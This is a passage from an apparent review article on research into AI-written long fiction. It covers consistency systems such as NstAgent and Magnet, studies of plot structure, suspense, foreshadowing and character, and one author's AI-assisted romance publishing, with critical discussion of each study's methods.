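Wan and Chen compared NstAgent with rolling summaries on 100 prompts, or 50 at the longest setting, using the same outlines for both methods. The table shows how many contradictions per 10,000 words the judge found in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story.

| Target length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent |
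|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent's stories had fewer contradictions at every length, and 39 percent fewer at 100,000 words. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger model, the two methods did equally well at 10,000 words. Wan and Chen suggest that a strong model can fit most of what matters in a story that short into an ordinary summary. In longer stories NstAgent had fewer contradictions, by 1.3 per 10,000 words at 20,000 words, 1.4 at 50,000 and 2.2 at 100,000.

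How much the gap on Luna keeps widening depends on how errors are counted. If each type of error counts only once per story, NstAgent's lead is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, so it does not grow after 20,000 words, and the last difference is not statistically significant. The state seems to help Luna with longer stories, but it is less clear that it helps more as they get longer.

Neither method comes close to producing a novel free of contradictions. At seven contradictions per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word book would contain about 70. The true number is probably lower, because the judge raises some false alarms and counts some contradictions twice, but a copy editor would still have many to fix.

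The state reduced different kinds of errors in the two models. In 100,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, contradictions about names fell from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words and those about appearance from 1.32 to 0.65. Wan and Chen attribute this to character states, which keep such facts word for word. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.6 Luna, for which neither figure changed by more than 0.01. Luna instead made fewer errors about quantities and about what characters remember. Future requirements are meant to prevent abandoned plot elements, but Luna's rate of these was almost the same with NstAgent (1.90) as with summaries (1.94).

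Wan and Chen also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words with parts of the system removed. The full version had 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. The rate rose to 9.4 without the state, even though the model looked back at earlier chapters far more often, and to 9.8 without the read, search and correct tools. With rolling summaries, it was 10.9. For this model, access to the earlier text was at least as useful as the state. The model corrected an error only about once in every two or three stories, so the tools mostly helped it avoid errors.

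Because the model writes its own state, it can also preserve a mistake. In a 10,000-word horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, a priest's superior is Bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Bishop Haldane in the fifth. Luna recorded the second name in the state, and later chapters used only that name. NstAgent compares a new entry with the earlier text only if the model runs a search, which Luna hardly ever did. The judge flagged 15 contradictions in this story, compared with 6 in the version with a rolling summary, which used one name for the bishop throughout. Wan and Chen chose this story as their system's worst case at that length with Luna, and they propose checking each new entry against the source chapter.

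NstAgent's performance also depends on the model it uses. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, its stories had 15.6 contradictions per 10,000 words and a writing-quality score of 4.8 out of 10. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for consistent chapters, good prose and accurate updates, reduced contradictions to 12.1 and raised the quality score to 5.2. The test covered 20 prompts and one training run.

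A 100,000-word story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $1.32 with NstAgent and $1.39 with rolling summaries. NstAgent resends the state with every request, and in one long story the state had grown to 18,500 words, a sixth of the story's length. NstAgent stays cheap because the provider charges much less for text it has recently processed. Without that discount, the 100,000-word story would cost $2.28 with NstAgent.

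The tests leave out the obvious alternative of putting all the earlier chapters in the prompt. A 100,000-word story fits easily into the largest context windows of 2026. Sending the whole text so far once before each of 40 chapters would take about 3.5 million tokens, while NstAgent sent 7.5 million. In the WSE-bench tests, a structured record made no measurable difference to the strongest models when they already had the full text. Wan and Chen's results therefore support using a narrative state over a rolling summary, but they don't show that it works better than supplying the full text.

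### Magnet

Magnet (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026, *From Personas to Plot*) develops the plot from what the characters try to do, without a fixed outline. It starts with a set of character descriptions and a goal for the story. At each step, Gemma 4 31B proposes each character's next action in a separate call. Gemini 2.5 Flash sends back actions that are vague, repetitive, implausible or out of character. Claude Opus 4.7 then chooses among the proposals and writes the next paragraph.

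Magnet also keeps a structured state, but only the actions that Opus selects can change it. In one story, Lucia is hiding a letter, and the state lists her as holding back evidence. When she reveals the letter, a new value replaces that entry.

When the characters reach their goal, Opus sets another. Ho and colleagues noticed that actions became repetitive after about 15 steps without success, so Magnet also replaces a goal at that point. Whole storylines began to repeat after about 40 steps, so every 40 steps the new goal moves the story into a different area, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family. These fixed limits keep the story moving, but they can also end a conflict just as it becomes interesting.

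The tests compared Magnet with StoryWriter, Opus 4.7 alone, and StoryBox, which simulates characters interacting and builds a plot from the results. Each system wrote five stories of about 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and five of about 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words). GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as editors, criticized the whole story, five random sections and five random sentences, and gave scores out of 100.

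| System | Criticisms, 20 pages | Criticisms, 100 pages | Score, 20 pages | Score, 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 alone | 208.0 | 200.7 | 76.8 | 71.0 |
| StoryBox | 104.9 | 105.4 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| StoryWriter | 120.3 | 106.4 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Magnet | 84.0 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

Magnet had the best averages at both lengths. Removing the critic, the structured state or the changing goals from the 20-page version raised the number of criticisms to 109–120 and lowered the score to 76–78, so all three seem to contribute.

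Magnet leads in the overall score, but not when the stories are scored as wholes. On that level, Opus alone scored 87.1 at 20 pages and Magnet 86.2. At 100 pages, StoryBox scored 86.2, Opus alone 81.5 and Magnet 80.0. Magnet's overall lead must therefore come from single sections and sentences, even though the system is meant to hold a long story together. At the whole-story level, however, the editors made about half as many criticisms of Magnet's stories as of StoryBox's. The two measures conflict, and with five stories per length, it is hard to tell which to believe.

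StoryBox and StoryWriter used GPT-5.4 to write their prose, while Magnet used Opus 4.7, so some of the difference between Magnet and the other two may come from the model. A 100-page story cost about $30 with Magnet, and a 20-page story about $6.

### Judges, readers and buyers

Language models did all the scoring for both NstAgent and Magnet. Wan and Chen acknowledge that their results concern the metrics and not the experience of reading. Their judge is also from the same model family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It gave nearly every NstAgent and rolling-summary story about 9 out of 10 for writing quality, using criteria drawn from the prompt. A dull story could do well on some of these criteria, such as whether the story was entirely dialogue, as one prompt requested, and how gradually it revealed a stranger's purpose.

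To check their automated editors, Ho and colleagues read the relevant passages without knowing which system had written each story, and agreed with 268 of 320 criticisms (84 percent). This suggests that most of the criticisms were fair, but it doesn't show how many faults the editors missed. Neither study had anyone read a whole story and report whether they enjoyed it or would have kept reading. The results show that these systems can produce novel-length text with fewer detectable faults, but not that people want to read it.

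A South African author who writes mostly romance under the pseudonym Coral Hart published 371 books with the help of AI between February 2025 and October 2026, according to an AFP interview in The Straits Times, *370 books in 20 months* (2026). Wilkins (2026) calculates in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* that this is about one book every 1.75 days.

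Hart had already worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI. She supplies the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines herself, and says a bare request for a book produces a "flaming dumpster fire of trash". She uses ChatGPT for dialogue, Claude for story structure and Grok for sex scenes. At first she needed two or three prompts per paragraph, but she can now draft a whole book in one sequence.

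Hart says the first draft is usually not good. She runs it through AI once for general editing and again to fix flat middles, dropped plot threads and characters whose eye colour has changed. A human proofreader then removes phrases that sound like AI and does some rewriting. Hart therefore fixes most inconsistencies after drafting, whereas NstAgent is designed to prevent them during writing and almost never revises earlier text.

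Hart estimates that she has sold more than a million books and earned more than US$1 million in 2026 by late October. If all of those books were AI-drafted, the average would be about 2,700 copies per title. She argues that readers return bad books, but she gives no return rates. She also trains other authors in her method and is about to launch software for them, so she has a commercial interest in the method's reputation. Her buyers may not know how she works, since she mentions AI only where a sales platform requires it. Even if her figures are right, they don't show how much the models contributed, because each book also depends on her outlines, her market research and the proofreader's changes.

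## Plot structure, suspense and endings

Even a story without contradictions can have a dull plot. In StoryScope, Russell and colleagues compared thousands of published short stories with model versions of the same premises to see what plots models choose without an outline. They found clear differences, though some may come from the prompts the models received.

### How StoryScope works

The human stories come from Books3, a collection of pirated e-books. For each of 10,272 stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a prompt of up to 120 words that could have led to it. One prompt was for a story of roughly 18,000 words about Temperance Brennan, a bioarchaeologist who reluctantly helps the police with two cases of burned human remains. Five models then wrote a story for every prompt, apart from 24 refusals: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. This gave up to six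 versions of each story, including the human original. The 61,608 versions average about 4,750 words.

Russell and colleagues did not decide in advance which differences to look for. They set aside 100 prompts, with their 600 stories, to find them:

1. GPT-5.1 filled in a template for each story, with fields for characters, events, causes, settings and time order. The template drops most of the wording, so the next step compares what happens and not how it sounds.
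2. GPT-5.1 compared the six templates for each prompt, without knowing who had written which story, and noted where they differed.
3. From these notes, GPT-5.1 proposed questions with fixed answers, some of them on a scale from 1 to 5. Merging near-duplicates reduced 408 questions to 304.

Gemini 3 Flash then answered the 304 questions for every story in the collection. Russell and colleagues used these answers to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether a human or a model wrote a story, and tested it on stories it had not seen. For the main test, they removed 47 questions that touch on style, leaving 257 about the narrative.

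The classifier scored 93.2 percent on a measure called macro-F1. The F1 score for human stories combines precision $P$, the share of stories labelled human that really are, with recall $R$, the share of human stories that the classifier finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 averages this score with the matching one for model stories. Plain accuracy would be misleading because five in six stories come from models. A program that always answered "model" would be right 83 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 45 percent because it would never identify a human story.

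A classifier that reads the raw text scored 99.9 percent at detecting model-written stories, so plot is not the best way to detect them. But narrative features show how these stories differ from human ones.

### The plots that models choose

The table shows some of the features that separate the two groups. The model figures are averages over all five models.

| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
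|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choice brings about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Continuity of the main chain of causes (1–5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Jumps in time (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Flashbacks and flash-forwards (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| How far a surprise changes the meaning of earlier scenes (1–5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |

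A typical model story therefore follows one line of action in order. Each event leads to the next until the main character makes a decision and comes to terms with something, and the narrator explains what the events meant. The piano tuner's story has the moral at the end, but its loose middle chapters are less typical, because at this length the models connected events slightly more tightly than the human authors did.

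These are tendencies, and some are weak. Differences in how the stories handle time are only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. More than half of the human stories also explain their theme, and more than half have no subplots. The classifier does well because it combines many small signals, including some about feelings, moral ambivalence and references to other books. With only the 30 most reliable features, it scored 84.8 percent.

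The models also differ from one another. Events in Claude's stories escalate less than in those from any other source, and its stories often include epilogues. Gossip plays a role in the plot in 64 percent of GPT-5.4's stories, against 44 to 55 percent for the other sources, and Gemini writes the tidiest endings. But these profiles overlap a good deal, and the classifier picked the right author out of six 68 percent of the time. The profiles may not be very stable either. The earlier version of the study's abstract that appears in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* lists dream sequences as GPT's distinctive habit, while the later version lists gossip.

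Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story is by treating its answers as coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions and averaging the distance to its 25 nearest neighbours. The average human story was at the 71st percentile for rarity and the average model story at the 49th. Among the six versions of a story, the human one was the rarest 58 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. Models do sometimes write unusual stories. The rarest 1 percent of the test stories included 42 by humans and 41 by models, although models had written five times as many of the test stories as humans.

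To see whether editing would hide these habits, Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple prose and similar faults in 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 percent. The small drop is unsurprising, because the edits left the plot alone and the classifier didn't use style. It confirms that a writer who only polishes a model's sentences will keep the model's plot. The researchers didn't test whether a writer could remove these habits by asking for a different plot.

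### How fair the comparison is

The biggest weakness is the prompts. Gemini had instructions to convey each story's "essence / theme / style", so the models received a theme along with the premise. The Brennan prompt even mentions how the case will change her view of the living and the dead. A model given a theme will probably make it visible in the story. A 120-word summary also has little room for subplots, so those in the original may never have reached the models. Some of the gap on both features could therefore come from the prompts, and a test using prompts with only a setting and a situation would show how much.

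Differences in length also complicate the comparison. The human stories averaged about 6,400 words, while those by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged about 3,000, half of what the prompts asked for. A shorter story has less room for a subplot or a flashback. The classifier did just as well on human and model stories of similar length, so length doesn't explain the overall result. But that check doesn't show how much of the gap in subplots would remain among stories of similar length.

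Gemini 3 Flash labelled the features and was also one of the five writers. Two people checked its labels for only 12 stories, and they agreed with each other less (0.74) than they did with the model on average (0.84). The findings about endings need particular caution because Sedaghat Payam's reviewer often corrected such labels.

The human sample is not typical of human writing either, because it consists of published stories, many from anthologies. Most had therefore passed at least one editor and often two. 404 Media lists Joyce Carol Oates, Stephen King and Harlan Ellison among the writers. The models wrote from one plain request, with no outline or revision. StoryScope therefore compares selected professional work with default model output, which is useful for detecting unedited AI fiction but is weaker evidence about the best plots a model can produce.

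The study also contains no evidence that the model stories are worse, because nobody in it rated how good the stories were. Jenna Russell told 404 Media that the aim was to separate human ideas from AI-generated ones, although the outlet concluded in its headline that the AI stories were worse. A straight timeline suits some stories, and a rare structure isn't necessarily a good one, since shuffling the scenes of any story could make it rarer. To show that tidy plots are a fault, a study has to connect them with something readers care about, such as suspense.

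### How soon the ending becomes predictable

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* measures suspense by having a language model score a story from 0 to 100 after each segment. But according to *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges tend to reward urgent language and emotional labels without checking whether the story withholds information. That paper instead measures how hard the ending is to guess.

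The test pauses a story after each sentence between the 10 percent and 99 percent marks. At each pause, Qwen3-32B, a small open model, writes 100 possible endings, and a second model counts how many don't match the real one. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a woman home and goes up to her apartment. With 91 percent of the story told, 45 of the 100 endings were still wrong. In some, he pulls her towards him, but in Updike's ending nothing happens.

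The table shows the average percentage of wrong guesses. The model stories are by the ten leaders on a creative-writing benchmark in early 2026.

| Source | Whole story | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Tell Me a Story (selected amateur work) | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| StoryStar (unselected amateur work) | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ten leading models | 63.0% | 21.5% |

The models' stories gave away their endings earliest, but the amateurs' stories were closer to the models' than to those in *The New Yorker*. The models' stories also resolved uncertainty faster. When something made the ending harder to guess, only 23 percent of the added uncertainty remained over the next ten positions, compared with 52 percent in *The New Yorker*.

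This measure is biased if language models tend to end stories in similar ways, as the clustering in StoryScope suggests, because Qwen will then guess another model's ending more easily than a person would. Sui and colleagues used different models for writing and for guessing, but that doesn't remove a tendency they all share. Having people guess the endings would be a better test.

The human checks are small. Five readers rated the tension in six stories, and their ratings correlated with the measure at 0.66, which could easily be chance with so few stories. The second model's verdicts on individual endings matched the majority verdict of human readers 68 percent of the time, about as often as two readers agreed with each other.

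An unpredictable ending also isn't necessarily suspenseful. If Updike's story ended with a meteor destroying the apartment building, it would still score extremely well. Sui and colleagues accept this and call unpredictability necessary but not sufficient for tension. It may not even be necessary in some genres, since readers of a romance know that the couple will end up together.

Planning made the models' stories harder to predict. Sui and colleagues had a model break a published story into seven steps, adapt these to a new idea, and specify what each step should reveal and hold back. The model then wrote the story from this plan. In the last fifth of the story, the share of wrong guesses rose from 13.7 to 34.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 18.5 to 29.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 32.9 to 44.3 for GPT-5.2. This closed between 26 and 43 percent of each model's gap with *The New Yorker*.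 However, the models had help, because the shape of the plot came from a human author.

### Surprise that seems inevitable

In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, the literary scholar Katherine Elkins (2026) argues that plots are hard for models because fiction depends on what she calls narrative causation, in which an event has to surprise readers when it happens and seem inevitable when they look back. Elizabeth and Darcy dislike each other at the start of *Pride and Prejudice*, and it is hard to see how they could marry, but by the end readers can hardly imagine them with anyone else. Even when readers know how a romance will end, they shouldn't be able to predict how the couple will get there.

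Her second argument is that earlier details have to change their meaning. A dinner party in a mystery may look like background until the murder, when it turns out to have given someone a motive or an opportunity. Elkins argues that this is difficult for a model because importance is easier to spot in most other writing. Writers of reports and articles repeat and emphasize the details that matter, while mystery writers try to hide them.

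Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* illustrates both demands (this gives away the ending). The narrator, Dr. Sheppard, helps the detective Hercule Poirot investigate Ackroyd's death. Suspicion falls on Ackroyd's stepson, who needs money, has married in secret and has disappeared. Someone has also moved a chair in Ackroyd's study, a seemingly trivial detail. Sheppard is the killer, and he used a dictaphone to make it seem that Ackroyd was still alive after Sheppard had left. The chair was there to hide the machine.

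The solution surprises most first-time readers because few suspect the narrator, but on rereading they can see that no other solution explains the chair. Christie had to either know about the dictaphone when she described the chair or go back and move the chair later. A model writing in one pass has to settle on the killer early or find a use for details it has already written. It can still read its earlier chapters and could turn a chair it mentioned by chance into a clue, but it would need luck to find enough such details.

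Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, put the same problem into mathematics. They imagine a careful reader who makes the best possible use of the clues and a gullible one who falls for every false lead. In a single story, the distance of either reader from the truth is

$$u = -\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reader gives to the real killer. Suppose there are four suspects. At the start both readers give Sheppard a probability of 1/4, so $u$ is 2 bits. Late in the book, the careful reader gives him 1/2, which is 1 bit, so the clues have been worth 1 bit. The gullible reader has fallen for the stepson and gives Sheppard only 1/16, which is 4 bits. That is 2 bits worse than a blind guess.

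The gap between the two readers is 3 bits: the 2 bits of misdirection plus the 1 bit of useful clues. Wagner and colleagues prove that, on average over many stories, this always limits what a mystery can do:

$$\text{misdirection} + \text{value of the clues} \le \text{gap between the readers}$$

A story with useful clues can't badly mislead a reader who interprets every clue carefully. To be misled and later see how the clues fit, a real reader must read gullibly before the solution and carefully afterwards. Wagner and colleagues call this change the hindsight gap, which is zero for a reader who is careful throughout. They also show that the gap gets harder to maintain as a story gets longer, because the writer must either keep the clues weak or mislead readers more strongly.

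A fair mystery should let a capable reader name the killer earlier than a gullible one. One study tested this on short mysteries by models that are now old. In four of ten stories by GPT-4o and six of ten by Llama-3.3-70B, the capable reader did not name the killer meaningfully earlier. Stories with more surprise were not more coherent, and newer or larger models did not consistently write fairer stories.

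Human detective stories don't consistently score higher than model-written ones on Wagner and colleagues' measure of fairness. The measure is the share of the story during which real readers pick the right culprit, minus the share during which a simulated gullible reader does. Five Poirot stories scored 0.325 and 54 model stories averaged 0.127, but six Sherlock Holmes stories averaged 0.067. Holmes stories are often more about how a crime happened than who did it, so the measure doesn't suit them. Readers still rated the human stories well above the model ones for fairness, coherence and enjoyment.

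### Whether models plan ahead

Models do plan over short stretches of text, and people often raise this as an objection to arguments like Elkins's. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Signals for "rabbit" were active inside the model before it wrote the first word of its line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the last word, so the model had been choosing earlier words to lead to the rhyme.

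Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models, the smallest with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). They recorded a model's internal activity at the end of many first lines that rhyme with "sing" and many that rhyme with "light", and took the average difference between the two. Adding this difference to the activity at a single token at the end of a new first line usually changed the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

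They also removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, although they could no longer see the line it was supposed to rhyme with. The earlier words of the second line must therefore have made a word with that sound more likely.

These results show that writing one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from planning. Elkins calls the rhyme result "genuine forward planning", but points out that it extends over only a line or two of verse. A rhyme is also easy to plan for because it always comes at the end of the line. A clue in a mystery might matter in the next chapter or twenty chapters later, and nobody has shown that a model has an internal plan of that kind.

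A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can name the killer in a murder mystery and list the clues before it starts the first chapter. Outline-based systems such as NstAgent do this planning as a separate step. The plans in *Spoiler Alert* kept endings uncertain for longer without any change to the models.

Elkins accepts much of this. Her explanation covers ordinary one-pass generation, and she thinks systems that develop several plots and then choose between them could do better. In her lab's early work on complete AI-generated novels, the same model wrote very different fiction depending on the prompts and the workflow. She concludes that what a model "cannot do" may depend partly on how people use it.

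The evidence for a deeper limit is indirect. Elkins cites a 2024 test in which models checked claims about novels. They were right 59.8 percent of the time when a single sentence could settle the claim, but 41.6 percent when it depended on the whole book. The study tested reading rather than writing, the models are old, and Elkins acknowledges that it doesn't measure surprise or inevitability. Her account of what a good plot requires is convincing, but it is not yet known whether current models can meet those requirements with an outline and several rounds of revision.

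### Foreshadowing and payoff

Foreshadowing is a more limited version of the same problem, which makes it easier to test. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou et al., 2026) divides it into three parts. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, one of Sir Henry's boots disappears from his hotel (the foreshadowing). Much later, the investigation reveals that the hound is real and that its owner needs something with Sir Henry's scent (the trigger). Only then can the story explain that the owner stole the boot to set the hound on him (the payoff). Explaining the theft before the trigger would spoil the suspense.

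Their system keeps a list of these triples. Before each new scene, it checks which triggers the story has reached and prompts the model to write the matching payoffs. It then removes those triples from the list and adds any new foreshadowing. NstAgent's list of future requirements works in a similar way, but it has no separate trigger to mark when a requirement must be met.

To test the system, Yun and colleagues collected 629 examples from summaries of 148 books. In the first experiment, they stopped each summary just before the payoff and asked a model for the next sentence. An LLM judge gave 1 point if the sentence fitted the original payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.57 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.66. With the system, they averaged 0.91 and 0.94.

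This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the system puts the expected payoff in the prompt. A model that is given the reason someone stole the boot will explain the theft better than one that isn't. The scoring also favours the original author's solution, so a model that invented a different but equally good use for the boot would probably score 0.5. The experiment shows that models follow a plan for a payoff when they are given one, but not that they can come up with a good payoff themselves.

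In the second experiment, the model read each summary one sentence at a time and had to say when the payoff had arrived. GPT-4.1 mini got within three sentences of the right place in 58 percent of cases with an ordinary prompt that described the foreshadowing, and in 70 percent with the system. With the ordinary prompt, it announced the payoff too early 235 times and too late 17 times. It often treated a character's intention or preparations as if the event had already happened.

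This resembles the early endings in *Spoiler Alert*, but this experiment tests reading and that one tests writing, so the two results may not share a single cause, such as treating a question as settled too soon. The models here were also small or old, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, found only 11 percent of the payoffs even with the system's help. Half of the payoffs came within 13 sentences of their foreshadowing, because summaries leave out almost everything in between. In a full novel, a payoff may come hundreds of pages after its clue, with many details in between that never matter.

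## Characters and how their feelings are shown

Critics of early model fiction complained about its characters as much as its plots. Nina Beguš compared human and AI stories based on the Pygmalion myth, in which a sculptor falls in love with his statue. She told Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley that the AI characters were "flat, generic and unmotivated". Later studies examine narrower questions, such as whether a character changes, who gets along with whom, and how the prose conveys fear. Their findings are less negative, but most are based on short stories.

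### Eight questions about a protagonist

In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a program, CASPER, that describes a story's protagonist using eight pairs of opposites from Baruch Hochman's 1985 book *Character in Literature*. They illustrate the pairs with the Harry Potter novels. Snape is complex because he is both jealous and loving, and his cruelty hides real care. Hagrid is simple because he acts only on loyalty and warmth. Dumbledore is opaque because he hides his motives. Fred Weasley is closed because he dies and leaves no major questions, while Draco Malfoy is open because his future is unresolved.

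For each pair, CASPER prompts Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, with the two definitions, the story and an instruction to choose one label and briefly explain the choice. For six of the pairs, the prompt also includes a labelled example of each kind.

To test this, trained students labelled the protagonists of 100 stories. Two people read each story, and a third settled any disagreement. The table compares CASPER's accuracy with that of a program that always gives the more common label.

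| Pair | Question | CASPER correct | Always the common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized / natural | Is the character an exaggerated type or lifelike? | 70% | 72% |
| Coherent / incoherent | Do the character's actions and feelings fit together? | 95% | 97% |
| Whole / fragmentary | Does the story fill in background and motives? | 76% | 78% |
| Literal / symbolic | Is this just a person, or does he or she stand for an idea? | 61% | 66% |
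| Complex / simple | Does the character have conflicting traits? | 81% | 87% |
| Transparent / opaque | Can readers tell what the character thinks? | 85% | 85% |
| Dynamic / static | Does the character change? | 87% | 73% |
| Closed / open | Does the ending settle the character's story? | 78% | 59% |

CASPER clearly beats the fixed answer only on change and closure. The comparison slightly understates CASPER's value, because it sometimes finds the rarer kind of character, which a fixed answer never does. Brei and colleagues expect its mistakes to even out over thousands of stories, but only random mistakes do. CASPER labeled 59 percent of the test protagonists literal, compared with 34 percent for the students. It also labeled too few characters stylized, 50 percent instead of 72 percent.

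### Where human and model protagonists differ

The main comparison used 200 stories from Reddit's r/shortstories forum and 4,400 stories that eight models wrote from matching prompts. The models were GPT-4o mini and seven open models from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, mostly from 2024. Average story length ranged from about 560 to 1,030 tokens across the models and was about 1,500 for the human stories. Both sets are far shorter than the fiction in the consistency tests.

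Most protagonists written by humans, and most written by models, were natural, coherent, whole, literal, complex, transparent and dynamic. The most common label differed on only one of the eight pairs, closure, where most human-written protagonists were open at the end and most model-written ones were closed.

Protagonists written by models were also more often stylized, symbolic and dynamic, though these differences were smaller. Brei and colleagues suggest that models tend to move a character from one clear emotion to another, for example from sadness to joy, and to draw a lesson from the change.

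The results on closure and change are the most believable because CASPER is most accurate there, but it still found fewer closed characters in the test stories than the students did (25 percent versus 41 percent). The gap between human-written and model-written stories may therefore be real even if most protagonists in the human-written ones are not open. The findings on stylized and symbolic characters are weaker.

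Model size made little difference. Smaller models wrote about 10 percent more stylized characters than larger ones, and the other results were nearly identical. But the larger models had only 14 to 70 billion parameters, so the comparison can't show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 write more varied characters.

Genre mattered more. The protagonists in the models' romances were almost all straightforward, while only 59 percent of those in their science fiction and fantasy were closed. Nearly all their thriller protagonists were transparent, which surprised Brei and colleagues because thrillers often depend on secrets.

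The tidy ending is also only a tendency, because the same premise can lead to a tidy ending in one story but not in another. When the seven open models wrote from each prompt three times, the closure label stayed the same for only 3 percent of prompts. Three coin flips all match 25 percent of the time, so the 3 percent probably includes only prompts where the models also agreed with each other.

### Missing mystery and safety training

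News reports in July 2026 presented the study as a finding about mystery. Tech Xplore's *Why AI fiction still feels flat* (2026) described mystery as a quality that makes human fiction memorable and that AI characters may lack. A Chinese report, IT之家's *AI 小说洞察* (2026), quotes the study's first author, Anneliese Brei, as saying that human writers often leave questions unanswered and that this ambiguity often makes a story memorable.

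The paper supports only part of this claim. It finds that models leave fewer questions open at the end, but also that human and model protagonists alike are overwhelmingly whole and transparent, so mysterious ones are rare in both groups. Brei and colleagues suggest that this may be because they looked only at protagonists, who are usually the most developed characters. They didn't test which characters readers remember.

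IT之家 adds that the researchers consider AI safety policies a main cause of stereotyped characters and happy endings. The paper doesn't mention safety training. The claim may come from its statement that models "play it safe", which there means tying up loose ends. A closed ending isn't necessarily a happy one, as Fred Weasley's death shows. Another Chinese account, 华侨网's *新研究分析AI创作小说为何平淡无奇* (2026), calls the models' characters "conservative" without blaming safety policies.

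Safety training could still play a part, but this study can't show it because all eight models had been through post-training and there was no base model to compare them with.

### Friends and enemies

*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) examined the relationships between all the characters in a story, whereas CASPER looks at one character at a time. Four models from 2024 each wrote about 250 science-fiction stories from a template that had them create the characters and plan the plot first. The human-written stories used for comparison were 168 works of science fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books.

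Their program turns each story into a signed network, a map of characters with a positive or negative link between each pair who meet:

1. It finds the characters' names and merges those that refer to one person, such as "Holmes" and "Sherlock Holmes".
2. It cuts the story into about 100 equal pieces and links any two characters who appear in the same piece.
3. A second program labels the mood of each piece as positive or negative.
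4. Each link gets a weight of +1 if the pieces that the two characters share are positive on balance, and −1 if they are negative.

The density of the network is the share of possible links that exist:

$$d = \frac{2m}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of characters and $m$ is the number of links. Five characters make ten possible pairs, so four links give a density of 0.4. If three of those links are positive and one is negative, the average weight is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. Clustering measures how often two characters who are both linked to a third are also linked to each other. Nonaka and Perry calculated it separately for positive and negative links.

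| Writer | Density | Average weight | Clustering, positive links | Clustering, negative links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Humans | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

An average weight of 0.66 means that about 83 percent of the links in a GPT-4o story are positive, compared with about 47 percent in the human stories. The models also wrote groups of characters who are all on good terms, while in the human stories the negative links formed the groups. The human stories varied more, with some much friendlier than the average and others much more hostile.

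The method measures the mood of a scene rather than the relationship between the characters. It would probably assign a negative link to two friends holding hands on a sinking ship, and a positive link to a poisoner and his victim at a cheerful party. Density also depends on the number of characters. A story with 30 characters has 435 possible pairs, most of which will never meet, so larger casts alone could explain some of the gap.

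Nonaka and Perry conclude that the model stories lack "dramatic dynamics", since friends who keep meeting in pleasant scenes leave little room for suspense. That is plausible, but the network can't show it directly because each pair of characters has one link for the whole story, so a friendship that ends in betrayal can look the same as one that never wavers. CASPER found that model protagonists change more often than human ones. The two results are compatible, because a hero can learn a lesson while all his friendships stay the same.

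### Naming a feeling, embodying it or leaving it out

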